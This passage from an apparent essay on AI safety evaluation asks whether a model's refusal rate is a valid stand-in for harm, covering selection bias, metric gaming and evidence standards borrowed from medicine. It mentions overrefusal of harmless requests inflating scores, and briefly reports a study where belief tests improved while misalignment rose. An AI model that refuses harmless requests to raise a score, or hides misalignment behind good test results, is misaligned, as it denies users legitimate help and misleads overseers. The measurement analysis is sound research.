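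After adjustment for scores on two knowledge tests, the strongest association was between the harmful-task benchmark and a separate jailbreak test (+0.72). Wang and colleagues point out that both measure compliance with harmful requests, so the agreement isn't evidence of safety in general. Comparisons across models are also weaker evidence than comparisons across interventions, because models from different companies differ in far more than their safety training.

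*Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is about software, but its design is worth copying. AI agents wrote tests for known bugs, and AI judges scored how well the agents had worked. The outcome was whether a test detected the bug, passed once the bug was fixed and was unaffected by an unrelated change to the code. Neither the agents nor the judges saw the material needed to determine this. Across 1,255 attempts, the scores from four smaller judges predicted the outcome to some degree, but adding them to the agent's visible result and cost did not detectably improve the prediction. Adding a larger judge's scores did improve it, though counts of simple actions such as searches and test runs could provide most of the same improvement. A refusal score should be tested in the same way against information the developer already has, which may be cheaper to collect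 and predict harm just as well.

#### Interventions chosen for their scores

Developers keep the interventions that score well, so the ones they study aren't a random sample. This selection wouldn't bias the estimate of a straight-line relationship if they measured refusals perfectly and selected on nothing else, but neither condition is realistic.

As with checkpoints chosen by their scores, part of the top-scoring candidate's lead is luck, and the error carries over into the predicted effect on harm. If 20 candidate recipes have true effects on refusals that average 5 points with a standard deviation of 3, and each is measured with a standard error of 2.5, the top-scoring candidate will show a rise of about 12.3 points, of which about 9.3 is real. Applying a slope of −0.4 from carefully measured past interventions predicts an effect on harm of −4.9 points, when the developer should expect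 −3.7.

Selection for release causes a different bias. Suppose a company releases a recipe, and therefore learns about its harm in use, only if refusals rose a lot or outside testers found little wrong. The released recipes with small rises in refusals will then be the ones with unusually safe answers. They flatten the line, which makes refusals look less useful than they are.

Optimizing for the score can also change how it relates to harm. Suppose each point of refusals on severe requests prevents 0.9 points of harm, and each point on harmless requests prevents none. If past recipes varied equally and independently in both, the slope of harm on the total score is −0.45. Once developers try to raise the total by any means, they will find many ways to add refusals of harmless requests. If the standard deviation of those refusals triples, the slope shrinks to −0.09, and a regression fitted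 to the old recipes predicts five times the benefit that the new ones deliver.

The remedy is to track the harm from a random sample of candidate recipes, including those that scored badly, and to refit the line whenever developers change what they optimise.

### Which evidence supports which use

Molenberghs et al. quote an international guideline on clinical trials that bases the case for a surrogate on three kinds of evidence: a plausible biological link, studies in which the surrogate predicts the outcome, and trials in which treatment effects on the surrogate correspond to effects on the outcome. A mediation result mainly strengthens the first, by showing that the link operated at least once. How much more evidence a developer needs depends on what the refusal rate is used for.

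| Use of the refusal rate | Evidence that would support it | What a mediated effect adds | When to stop relying on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring a released model | Refusals predict separately graded harm in that model's own traffic | Little, since prediction is enough | The model, its filters or its users' requests change |
| Comparing similar interventions | Randomised comparisons of many interventions of the same kind, with correct predictions for some left out of the fitting | A reason to expect the pattern to hold for others that work the same way | An intervention changes the answers, or which requests the model refuses |
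| Training target | The evidence for comparing interventions, plus runs that optimised the refusal rate at increasing strength while separately measured harm kept falling | Not enough, because training can change what refusals are | Refusals rise and harm stops falling |

Monitoring a proxy requires the least evidence because the developer isn't trying to change it. A sudden drop in refusals of severe requests is a good reason to investigate, even if nobody knows how much harm each refusal prevents.

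The refusal rate is easier to defend as a first screen for comparing interventions than as the final test. *Prentice's Approach and the Meta-Analytic Paradigm* makes a similar distinction in medicine, where surrogates are more acceptable in the early phases of drug development than as full replacements for the outcome. A developer might use refusals, split by severity, to cut 20 recipes to five, then measure harm for those five and a few of the rejected recipes. If the developer measured harm only for the five, the screen could discard a recipe like safe-completion training every time without anyone noticing.

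No published work supports using the refusal rate as the sole training target. Jose and Stastny's documents moved all eleven belief tests in the intended direction while misalignment rose, and this happened without training on the tests. A developer who still trains on refusals should evaluate every checkpoint considered for release on a measure of harm that is not used in training.
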